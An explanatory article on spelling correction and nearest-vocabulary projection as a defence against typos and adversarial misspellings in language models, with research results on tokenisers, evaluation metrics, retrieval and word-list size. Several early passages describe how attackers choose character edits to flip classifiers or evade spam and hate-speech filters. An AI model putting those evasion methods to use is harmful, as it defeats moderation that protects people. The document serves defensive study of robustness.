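# Spelling correction and nearest-vocabulary projection as a defence against character-level noise in language models

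## How spelling errors disrupt a language model and where correction fits in

Spelling correction can defend a language model against misspelled words by rewriting them before they reach the model. Here, "language model" means any neural network that takes text as input, whether it answers questions or filters spam. Changing a few letters of the input can change such a network's output, even when a human reader would hardly notice the difference. The simplest version of the defence is nearest-vocabulary projection, which replaces each input word that isn't in a list of known words with the closest word on the list.

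Character-level noise means changes to single characters in a text, whether a typist made them by accident or someone chose them to mislead the model.

### Typing accidents and chosen edits

Four edits recur in research on the subject. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, define them as follows:

- Swap: two neighbouring letters change places ("beautiful" becomes "beuatiful").
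- Drop: a letter disappears ("downbeat" becomes "dwnbeat").
- Add: a new letter appears ("doctor" becomes "docttor").
- Keyboard: a neighbouring key replaces the right one ("doctor" becomes "dovtor").

They allowed these edits only between a word's first and last letters, and excluded words of fewer than four letters and function words such as "the". The restriction comes from psycholinguistic studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place.

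Other researchers count different edits as character-level noise. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, tabulate the edits used in four well-known attacks. All four replace characters, three swap them, three insert and delete them, and one scrambles whole words. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, cite work in which extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective tool gave to abusive words. A stray space inside a word is hard for a word-by-word corrector to fix because it splits the word into two fragments.

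Accidental and deliberate spelling errors can look identical, but they differ in where they fall. A typo is as likely to hit an unimportant word as an important one, while an attacker targets the word that the model's output depends on. Deliberate errors are usually meant to get past a filter. Spammers misspell words to get their mail into the inbox, people under automated censorship do it to talk to one another, and abusive users do it to avoid hate-speech detection.

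In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internals to calculate which word to change for the most harm, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs and has to experiment. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that Alsmadi and colleagues describe, ranks words by their effect on the classifier's output and then edits the highest-ranked ones. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit in a sentence until one flipped the prediction. With a single edit per sentence, this search reduced the accuracy of a film-review classifier built on Google's BERT model from 90.3% to 45.8%.

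### From letters to word pieces

Most language models take numbered pieces of text as input, not letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these pieces, which come from a fixed list called the tokeniser vocabulary. The model uses each piece's number to look up a row of figures in a table learned during training, and all its later computation starts from those rows.

The list of pieces comes from data. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the procedure starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in a body of text, until the list reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single pieces and rarer words as several. A misspelling is usually a rare string, so it usually breaks up. (There are exceptions: a tokeniser that learned from web text full of the typo "teh" may well hold "teh" as one piece.)

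Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, show what several widely used tokenisers do with "doctor" when its last two letters change places.

| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Aya, Tekken | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

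With most of these tokenisers, the model receives a correctly spelled "doctor" as one row of numbers, shaped in training by many sentences about doctors. After the swap, it receives two or three rows learned mainly from other strings, and must infer the intended word from these and the rest of the sentence. ByT5 works on bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, so the swap only reorders two of the six symbols it receives.

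To find out how much the tokeniser matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, starting values and training corpus, each with a different tokeniser. The models have about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is small by current standards. The team gave them easy multiple-choice items such as "The capital of France is", in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, and then altered versions that native speakers had prepared. Their measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

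(accuracy on the original items − accuracy on the altered items) / accuracy on the original items

The average drop under noise (which includes typos, neighbouring-key errors, deleted characters, lost spaces and misread scans) was 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. These drops are fractions of the starting score, so a model that starts at 95% and drops by 0.15 ends at about 81%. Part of the gap between languages comes from one condition, Chinese written in Latin letters without spaces, where the drop was 0.53. The drops for plain typos were closer, at 0.15 in English, 0.17 in Turkish and 0.23 in Italian.

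Altıntaş and colleagues attribute much of this damage to familiar words breaking into unfamiliar pieces, and they present ByT5 as the more resilient design. Their results only partly support this. On English spelling and grammar errors, ByT5 had the smallest drop, 0.04 against an average of 0.11, but under English noise it lost 0.14, close to the average. TokenMonster had the smallest loss under noise, 0.10. It is a tokeniser with only 32,000 pieces that tends to split a word the same way whatever its capitalisation or spacing. However, the model that used it was also the least accurate on the original items.

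All fourteen models lost accuracy to noise, but the ranking of individual tokenisers is also somewhat uncertain. Under English noise, the drop ranged from 0.10 to 0.19 across the models. When the team trained the Llama-3.2 version from three different sets of random starting values, with the tokeniser held fixed, the drop still ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, more than half the spread across all fourteen models.

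An error can do harm even when the model doesn't split the misspelled word into pieces. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although each word is a single piece. This is a real-word error, a misspelling that is itself a valid word. It matters for correction because checking words against a list cannot catch it.

With the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, larger models were more robust to noise. The English drop fell from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at one billion and 0.09 at seven billion, although the paper's general conclusion is that size has little effect on robustness. Twenty models from outside the project averaged a drop of 0.06, but the comparison is rough because they differ from the project's own models in many ways, including far longer training for most of them.

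### Two ways to measure closeness

A spelling corrector needs a rule for deciding which known word is nearest to a misspelling such as "doctro". One such rule uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. In its best-known form, Levenshtein distance, the permitted changes are inserting, deleting and substituting a character, and each counts as 1. The distance between "Hello" and "Haloo" is 2, because turning the first into the second takes at least two changes, replacing the "e" with an "a" and the second "l" with an "o".

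A computer finds the number by filling in a table. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, so d(i, 0) = i, and likewise d(0, j) = j. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the letters at positions i and j match and 1 if they differ. The three terms correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The last cell holds the distance between the whole words.

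Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as two edits, so "doctro" is two edits from "doctor". Damerau-Levenshtein distance adds the swap as a fourth operation that counts as one edit, which puts the two words one edit apart. A corrector that considers only words within one edit would therefore find "doctor" only if it used Damerau-Levenshtein distance.

The alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or part of a word. Each row in a language model's lookup table, for example, is the embedding of a word piece. Words that are alike in some respect have embeddings that lie close together, and the training determines which respect. Many embeddings put "doctor" near "nurse" because the meanings are related. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, instead trained theirs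 on pairs of correct and misspelled words so that similar spellings would lie close together.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings u and v point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u| |v|). It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### A corrector in front of an unchanged model

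The defence runs a spelling corrector before the language model. Suppose the input is "The doctro is in". The corrector splits it at the spaces and looks up each word in its reference vocabulary, the list of words it accepts as correct and uses as replacements. It finds "the", "is" and "in", but "doctro" is an out-of-vocabulary word, so it substitutes the nearest entry, "doctor". The language model's own tokeniser then splits the corrected sentence, and the model receives the same input as it would without the error. Pruthi and colleagues write this arrangement as C ∘ W, where the word recogniser W runs first and the classifier C runs on its output.

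The reference vocabulary is easy to confuse with the tokeniser vocabulary. The reference vocabulary holds whole words. Khan and colleagues used the words of their training set and suggested that a full list of German words would do better. The tokeniser vocabulary holds pieces, from 259 in ByT5 to more than 250,000 in the largest that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. Checking words against the tokeniser vocabulary would be a poor test of spelling, because most tokenisers can build any string from their pieces, and some split correctly spelled words. GPT-4o's tokeniser encodes "doctro", which no English word list would contain, as "doct" and "ro". The tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual model, splits "sulfur" into "su" and "lfur", although the word is in any English dictionary.

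The main alternative to correcting the input is to make the model itself tolerant of errors. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes several such methods under the heading of adversarial training. Some add misspelled examples to the training data, and others change the loss function to penalise vulnerability to small harmful changes in the input. Both approaches require retraining the model, and Khan and colleagues point out that generating adversarial examples during training takes a lot of computation.

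Pruthi and colleagues trained the corrector W separately from the classifier C, so the same W can be placed in front of any number of classifiers. W can also learn from unlabelled text, which is far more plentiful than text labelled for a particular task. An operator who can only send text to somebody else's model, and cannot retrain it, can still run a corrector on the text first.

The drawback is that the corrector acts on every input, including clean ones. If a customer writes the name of a new drug that is not on the corrector's word list, the corrector may change it to a common word. This is a false correction, the replacement of a word that was right as written, and the model cannot recover the original. Goyal and colleagues remark that a spell checker can easily detect character-level attacks. It is easy to detect that "doctro" is not on the list, but harder to tell whether an unlisted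 word is an error and, if so, which word the writer meant.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

A corrector can help on altered text and do harm on unaltered text, so its effect must be measured separately on each. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that the system gets right. A drop in clean accuracy after adding the corrector measures the harm from its false corrections.

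Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the system gets right under every edit the attacker may make. In the notation of Pruthi and colleagues, with s for a sentence, y for its true label and A(s) for the set of altered versions open to the attacker, it is

R = E_s [ min over s′ in A(s) of 1[C(s′) = y] ]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a sentence fails if even one edit makes the prediction wrong, and E_s averages over sentences. This measure is much stricter than the relative drop that Altıntaş and colleagues report, which averages over alterations that were not chosen to make the model fail.

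Attack success rate is the share of a system's initially correct classifications that an attack turns into errors. Suppose a filter classifies 90 of 100 messages correctly and an attacker can make it fail on 45 of those 90. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 45% and attack success rate is 50%. If the attacker tries every permitted edit and may also leave the text unchanged, attack success rate equals 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy.

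Authors do not always state the denominator of the attack success rate. Khan and colleagues report a rate of 93.5% against an undefended classifier without defining the term. The classifier was right on only 69% of examples before the attack, so 93.5% can hardly be the share of all examples that went from right to wrong. They probably used the definition above.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searched. For attacks with two edits per sentence, Pruthi and colleagues kept the most damaging single edit and then looked for a second one, because trying all pairs would have taken far longer. They note that the resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a fuller search could find damaging pairs that theirs missed.

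## Deciding whether a system needs a correction step

A correction step is worth adding only if spelling errors reduce the system's performance and the corrector recovers part of the loss. Both the loss and the recovery vary with the model, language, task and kind of error, so an operator has to measure them on the system in question. Published results mainly help operators guess where the losses will be.

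### Running the same test set three ways

The measurement needs one set of test items with known answers. The operator runs the items clean, then with spelling errors added, and then with the same errors after the corrector has worked on them. Everything else stays fixed, including the prompt and the scoring. The clean score minus the noisy score is the damage. The share of it that the corrector repairs is

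recovery = (corrected − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

A system that scores 80 on clean text, 70 on noisy text and 76 on corrected text has a recovery of 0.6. When noise lowers the score by only a point or two, recovery means little, because a handful of items can move it from 0 to 1.

The score lost to noise also roughly limits how much a corrector can help, since even a perfect one could only restore the clean text. So it makes sense to test the system on clean and noisy text first, and to build a corrector only if the scores differ by enough to matter.

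A further run, with clean text passed through the corrector, measures how much false corrections lower the score. If correction gains g points on noisy inputs and loses c points on clean ones, and a share p of all inputs is noisy, it raises the average score when p·g > (1 − p)·c. With a gain of 2 points and a loss of half a point, correction helps only if more than a fifth of the inputs are noisy.

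The added errors should resemble those users make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator of such errors called MulTypo. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the language's keyboard, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, and alters long words more often than short ones. On average, readers judged 10.0 of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a generator that made the same kinds of edit without a keyboard model.

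The choice of typo generator can greatly change the result. With four typos for every ten words, a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters scored 42.7 on maths word problems with typos from MulTypo, 36.2 with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0 with typos from the generator without a keyboard model. A test with random edits can therefore exaggerate the need for a corrector, while MulTypo may understate it on maths because it never alters numbers.

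Noise rates are also hard to compare between studies. Zhao and colleagues use 10% to mean about one typo for every ten words. Other researchers change each character with 10% probability, which alters about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵).

### What typing errors cost large language models

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages. They put typos in the test questions but not in the instructions. The table gives the relative drop in score for the instruction-tuned models at the 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

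| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models coped better with noise in two of the families, but size made no clear difference in Qwen. The effect of noise also depended on the task. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models scored almost the same as on clean text when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from above 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. Maths problems were more sensitive to noise, and the Gemma models dropped from about 48 to 33 on them at the 40% rate. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which would be an easy substitute for a corrector, raised some scores but barely changed the gap between clean and noisy text.

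In English, typos often lowered scores too little for a corrector to recover much. The Gemma models scored 56.4 on clean English and 57.5 with typos at the 10% rate, a difference probably due to chance. The same models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, and the Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently the most robust language, but in their own results the Qwen models lost more in English (5.6%) than in French (3.3%) or German (4.0%).

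A single typing error can do more damage in some writing systems than in others. Many people type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese script. Typing "sanka" gives 参加, "participation", but typing "sanak" gives 三亜k, which is nonsense and shares no character with the intended word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) simulated such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions, altering 10% of the eligible characters or words in each, and tested eleven models with between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters on them.

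Average accuracy fell from 0.609 to 0.562 when keys were swapped and to 0.542 when a wrong key replaced the right one. Stronger models also lost accuracy. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.708 to 0.615 with replaced keys. On a test of everyday knowledge, where the models averaged 0.847 on clean questions, each kind of error lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

The other errors tested had almost no effect. Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike, which is a real-word error, left average accuracy at 0.605. The test design may explain some of this robustness, since the substitutions used a preset list of sound-alike words and many questions may have contained few of them. Still, the losses came from errors that turned words into nonsense. A corrector that measures edit distance on the finished Japanese text would struggle with these, because 三亜k is far from 参加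 even though the keystrokes differ by one swap. Correcting the keystrokes would work better, if the system has access to them.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compares how much character errors and deleted words change a model's input. Tao and colleagues replaced each character with a random one with 10% probability, and separately deleted each word with the same probability. They then measured the edit distance between the clean and noisy sequences of word pieces, divided by the length of the clean sequence. Across five tokenisers, this distance was 0.66 to 0.86 for character changes and 0.09 to 0.11 for deleted words, a ratio of 6 to 10. The ratio fell towards 4 at higher noise rates, so they give the overall range as 4 to 10.

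Much of this ratio comes from comparing edits at equal rates, since replacing a tenth of the characters affects far more words than deleting a tenth of the words. The gap is smaller for single edits, where changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 pieces and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. The number of altered pieces is also an imperfect measure of harm. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the piece sequence equally, a word edit moved the text's embedding about three times as far as a character edit. This is plausible because a misspelled word still carries some trace of its meaning, unlike a deleted one.

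They also measured how far character noise shifted the probabilities that 18 language models assigned to the next word piece. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 at most. At the 10% rate it ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, and was highest for the two largest models, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues found smaller accuracy losses in some larger models, but the two results are compatible because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its answer.

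None of these three studies corrected the input before passing it to the model, so they show where the damage occurs but not how much of it a corrector could repair. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### A three-way comparison in Hausa

In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, Wali and Nisioi (2025) ran all three versions of the test and included a recent commercial model. Hausa, a West African language with about 80 million speakers, has several hooked letters that people often type as plain b, d, k or y, and writers often join or split words wrongly. A missing space can reverse a sentence's meaning. "Abincin ba shi da daɗi" means "the food is not delicious", but joining "ba shi" into "bashi" changes it to "food bought on credit is delicious". Because "bashi" is a valid word, checking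 against a word list would miss the error.

There was no collection of Hausa errors with corrections, so Wali and Nisioi made one by adding errors to more than 400,000 clean sentences. They adjusted the error probabilities until the edit distances resembled those in about 10,000 Hausa tweets. A lost space had a probability of 0.15, and no other change had a probability above 0.02. The resulting noise was heavy enough that restoring the original test sentences took about one word-level edit for every two words.

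Instead of using nearest-vocabulary projection, they further trained neural models that already had some training in Hausa to "translate" noisy sentences into clean ones. The version they recommend, based on the 418-million-parameter translation model M2M100, cut the word-level edits needed per hundred words from 50 to 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, when prompted to correct the text, left 27. A native speaker who checked 500 corrected sentences judged 71.6% correct and found only 1.4% worse than the noisy input.

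They then gave GPT-5.4 the original, noisy and cleaned versions of several standard tests. The last column below shows the recovery formula applied to their scores.

| Test | Original | Noisy | Cleaned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU (multiple-choice knowledge, accuracy %) | 79 | 74 | 76 | 40% |
| AfriMGSM (maths word problems, accuracy %) | 58 | 49 | 49 | 0% |
| AfriXNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy %) | 73 | 64 | 66 | 22% |
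| Named-entity recognition (F1) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 40% |

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its F1 score combines the share of reported names that are right with the share of real names that the model found. Noise hurt this task most because the model has to mark exactly where each name begins and ends, and missing spaces obscure those boundaries. Correction nearly doubled the F1 score on noisy text but left some boundaries wrong.

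The two-point gains on AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI are weak evidence of a benefit. AfriMMLU has 500 questions, 100 in each of five subjects, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points. In international law, the score was 82% on the cleaned questions and 79% on the originals, a difference that Wali and Nisioi treat as accidental.

Translation into English gives firmer support for a correction step, because cleaning the noisy sentences raised the BLEU scores of all four systems tested. BLEU measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one. GPT-5.1 scored 33.3 on the original sentences, 24.5 on the noisy ones and 27.3 on the cleaned ones, so cleaning recovered 32% of the lost points. It recovered 22% for Google Translate, 38% for the open model NLLB-200 and 43% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

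Whether partial recovery justifies adding a corrector depends on the task. In the maths test, this corrector would have added computation and delay without any gain. In named-entity recognition the gain was large, but an F1 of 0.37 is still poor, so a system that depends on exact names would also need cleaner input, for instance by asking users to confirm names. For translation, recovering a quarter to two-fifths of the loss may well justify a small extra model if much of the incoming text is this noisy.

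The corrector itself can also cause low recovery. It may miss errors or replace a correct word with a near-synonym, which Wali and Nisioi observed in some of the models they trained. A better corrector might repair more, but only where the noisy text still contains enough information to recover the original.

Two features of the comparison limit how far it applies to an ordinary spelling corrector. It did not test clean text passed through the corrector, so the effect on users who type correctly is unknown. The corrector could also use the whole sentence to restore spaces, which a word-by-word lookup cannot do. The result is also likely to depend on the language. The specialised corrector helped because it handled Hausa spelling better than GPT-5.1 did. The comparison doesn't show how much a word-list corrector would help a frontier model in English, where the model has probably seen most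 common misspellings already and a small corrector may add nothing.

### Correcting the search query

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents before the language model answers. The search step may need correction even if the model handles typos well.

Keyword search matches exact words, so "doctro" finds only documents with the same typo. Embedding search computes a single embedding for the whole query and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to it. A misspelling changes the query's embedding, which may change which documents rank highest. The answering model can often infer a misspelled word from the rest of the question, but that doesn't help if the search has already returned the wrong documents.

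Tao and colleagues tested this with nine embedding models on SciFact, a collection of scientific texts, by adding noise to the queries and leaving the documents clean. They scored the models on how high they ranked relevant documents in the first ten results. When each character had a 10% chance of being replaced, the models kept between 56% and 77% of their score on clean queries. When each word had a 10% chance of being deleted, they kept 92% to 97%, though as before this altered far fewer words. Tao and colleagues expect input cleaning to help embedding search most and language models less. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but they measured the two kinds of model on different scales and did not test a corrector on either.

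The ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses such a correction step. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions using more than 30,000 of the collaboration's documents. A small language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, first corrects the spelling of the query and rewrites follow-up questions so that they make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with the thing it refers to. The system then runs an embedding search and a keyword search on the rewritten query and merges the results.

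The system corrects spelling only in the mode where a language model writes an answer. Users can also choose a plain search mode, which returns a list of documents without the rewriting step, so a misspelled query goes to the search engine as typed. Plain search seems to need correction at least as much, but an additional model call would slow it down. In the answering mode, the small model already rewrites follow-up questions, so correcting the spelling in the same call takes little extra time.

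Egan and colleagues tried a method in which a language model drafts a plausible answer and adds it to the search query. This found more of the relevant documents but often introduced invented content, so they left it out. The software also has an option to rewrite queries more freely, which is off by default. In a collection full of specialised terms such as "crack veto", a free rewrite could easily replace a correct term with a wrong one.

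They report no figure for the benefit of the correction step. Their benchmark would probably not show a benefit, because a language model wrote most of the test questions from the documents, and such questions rarely contain typos. An operator can test whether correction helps search by taking real queries, or adding realistic errors to clean ones, and comparing how often the right document comes back with and without the corrector. The system can also search with the corrected query but give the answering model the user's original wording. A false correction can then still spoil the search, but the model sees what the user wrote.

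### Training on noisy text

An operator who can retrain the model may not need a corrector. Tao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each of two Qwen2.5 models twice, once on clean examples and once on a mixture that included inputs with random character changes. The tasks were sorting news articles into four topics and deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. The table gives accuracy at four noise rates.

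| Model and task | Training text | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | clean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 1.5B, news | noisy | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B, reviews | clean | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1.5B, reviews | noisy | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 7B, news | clean | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 7B, news | noisy | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7B, reviews | clean | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
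| 7B, reviews | noisy | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Training on noisy text preserved clean accuracy in two of the four cases Tao and colleagues report, although they describe it as preserved overall and emphasise gains of up to 19 points. In the other two cases, it lowered clean accuracy by three or four points, and accuracy was still lower at noise rates of 10% and 20%. It helped only when 30% of the characters were random, which is rare in real messages. Noisy training can therefore have the same drawback as a corrector, lowering accuracy on clean text while raising it on noisy text, and it needs the same tests.

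The timing and strength of the training also matter. When Tao and colleagues trained finished models further on noisy examples, one setting brought task accuracy close to zero, although the models' response to noise appeared to improve. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the models kept their accuracy on clean text and gained 5 to 8 points on film reviews. These results all concern random errors, and a model that handles them may still fail on edits chosen by an attacker.

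Wali and Nisioi's results on classifying Hausa sentences by genre also suggest that training on noisy text can make correction unnecessary. They trained a separate small classifier on each version of the text, and accuracy was 80% for the original, 78% for the noisy and 81% for the corrected version. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The classifier trained on noisy text may have adapted to the errors, leaving little for correction to improve. For sentiment in Hausa tweets, accuracy was 78% with both noisy and corrected text.

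Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, took this approach to an extreme. They trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text in which the inner letters of every word were put in alphabetical order, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". Any scramble of a word's inner letters then gives the same string, so swapping them has no effect. They report that performance fell less than they had expected. One reason is that only 1,372 of the roughly 1.1 million distinct strings in a large collection of British English become identical under this rule. But some of these, including "form" and "from", are very common, and the model has to tell them apart from context. The method also does not help with missing, added or mistyped letters.

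### Reading words as images

A model can also take images of words as input. People can read a word with an odd character in it because the word still looks much the same, and researchers have tried to give models this advantage. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) drew each word piece as an image 50 pixels wide and 20 high. A trained layer converted the image into an embedding, which replaced the usual row from the lookup table. The rest of the network was an ordinary language model that predicted the next piece as text.

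An image-based model was compared with a standard model of similar size, trained on the same English books and Wikipedia articles, on test passages in which some characters had been replaced with characters from other alphabets. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. With one character in ten replaced, perplexity rose from 269 to 18,581 for the standard model and from 139 to 185 for the image-based one.

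The comparison favours the image-based model. Yang and colleagues assumed that a noisy sentence splits into the same pieces as the clean one, although they acknowledge that noise usually changes the split. In real use, the model would often receive pictures of unfamiliar fragments. Their main example of noise also replaces characters with ones that look similar, which helps any method based on appearance. A missing or mistyped letter changes the picture more, and they did not test typing errors separately.

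Both models were very small, and a perplexity above 100 even on clean text is poor. A model also has to be trained with an image-based input layer to use one, so this option is open only to people who build or retrain language models.

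## Choosing the list of words to correct towards

An operator who adds a corrector has to give it a reference vocabulary. Nearest-vocabulary projection works only if every word the writer intended is in that vocabulary (the closed-vocabulary assumption).

### What happens when the assumption fails

Write V for the reference vocabulary, t for the word the writer intended and w for the word that arrives. The assumption is that t ∈ V for every t. Nearest-vocabulary projection then computes

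f(w) = w if w ∈ V; otherwise the v ∈ V with the smallest distance d(w, v)

Mihov and Schulz (2004), in *Fast Approximate Search in Large Dictionaries*, take as candidates all dictionary words within a small edit distance of the input, on the explicit condition that the dictionary covers every possible input word.

The function f returns only words in the vocabulary V. If a word t is missing from V, the corrector wrongly changes t every time the writer spells it correctly, unless a backoff leaves some unrecognised words alone.

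When t is in V, the corrector can still pick the wrong neighbour, or miss a real-word error because the misspelling is itself in V. Adding words to V makes false corrections rarer and real-word errors more common.

The assumption that an unknown word is an error often fails in ordinary documents. *Development of a Spelling List* (McIlroy, 1982) describes the word list behind spell, the Unix spelling checker. An average run turned up about 15 unknown words. The first time a document was checked, typically only half of the unknown words were errors, and the rest were mostly unusual names, abbreviations and symbols. Kernighan, Church and Gale later wrote a program that ranked possible corrections for each word spell rejected. If such a program had automatically replaced every rejected word in a new document, about half of its changes would have been false corrections at McIlroy's rate.

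### The example of "abut"

A short list of common words probably lacks "abut", which means to share a border with something and is one letter short of "about". A corrector using that list can repair "abut" when someone types it for "about", but it makes the same change when a surveyor writes that two plots abut each other. A corrector using a full dictionary, which contains "abut", leaves the surveyor's sentence unchanged but misses the typing error.

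Mitton, Hardcastle and Pedler (2007), in *BNC! Handle with care! Spelling and tagging errors in the BNC*, found 8 genuine uses of "abut" and 30 cases where it was an error for "about" in the written part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of mostly published texts. A corrector with the full list, which includes "abut", would leave all 38 unchanged and get 8 right. With the short list, which omits "abut", it could get up to 30 right, but it might sometimes choose "but", which is also one edit away. The short list does better if the corrector repairs more than 8 of the 30 errors (about 27%).

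"Abut" was one of several words that occurred more often as an error than as itself:

| Word | Genuine uses | Errors | Intended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| calender | 0 | 14 | calendar |
| ail | 2 | 54 | all |
| tor | 3 | 65 | for |
| posses | 5 | 10 | possess |
| abut | 8 | 30 | about |
| rime | 25 | 29 | time |

In each row, a rare word resembles a much more common one. Most rare words have no such neighbour, and someone who types "okapi" almost certainly means the animal. Mitton and colleagues looked through about 4,000 pairs of similar words and found only about seventy words that were errors in a tenth or more of their occurrences. The search was quick and may have missed some. Some of the errors look like scanning mistakes, such as "ail" for "all". But editors and proofreaders had checked many of these texts, so emails and chat messages probably contain more errors for each genuine use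 of a rare word.

Removing rare words from the list does not help with errors that produce common words. Mitton (1996), in *Spellchecking by computer*, describes about 4,000 errors from the free writing of pupils of school-leaving age. Of these, 40% were real-word errors, in which the pupil had written a different word, often a familiar one. When the intended word was a function word such as "of" or "be", the error produced a different function word 80% of the time. Any usable list contains these words, so a corrector can catch such errors only by looking at the rest of the sentence.

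### The dispute over list size

Peterson (1986), in *A note on undetected typing errors*, recommended small, topic-specific word lists because they let fewer errors through. The argument rested on a calculation, which *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* (1997) sets out. Peterson's program took a list of 369,546 words and generated every possible single-character error in each. With an alphabet of 28 characters (the letters, the hyphen and the apostrophe), the number of possible errors in a word of n letters is

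n deletions + 28(n + 1) insertions + 27n substitutions + (n − 1) swaps = 57n + 27

The word "about" has 312 possible errors. The whole list gave 205,480,845, of which 988,192, or roughly 0.5%, were other words on the list.

In real text the share is higher, because short words are more frequent and closer to one another in spelling. A slip in "sat" is much more likely to give another word, such as "set" or "sit", than a slip in "antirrhinum". Peterson therefore weighted the words by frequency and repeated the calculation for shorter lists that left out the rarest words. The estimates below come from the 1997 paper and from Kukich (1992), in *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*.

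| Size of list | Single-character errors that give another listed word |
|---|---|
| small | 2% |
| 50,000 words | 10% |
| 100,000 words | 13% |
| about 350,000 words | almost 16% |

Most of the increase comes from the first 50,000 words. Cutting the largest list to 100,000 words would lower the share by only about three points, so an operator who wants a really low figure needs a very short list. (The word recognisers of Pruthi and colleagues, with 10,000 and 78,000 words, fall in the range where the share rises fastest.)

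Damerau and Mays (1989) argued for larger lists in *An examination of undetected typing errors*. Kukich reports that they worked with more than 22 million words of text from various genres and extended a frequency-ranked list from 50,000 to 60,000 words. The longer list removed 1,348 false rejections (correct words flagged as errors) and added 23 false acceptances (errors the checker missed), a ratio of about 59 to 1.

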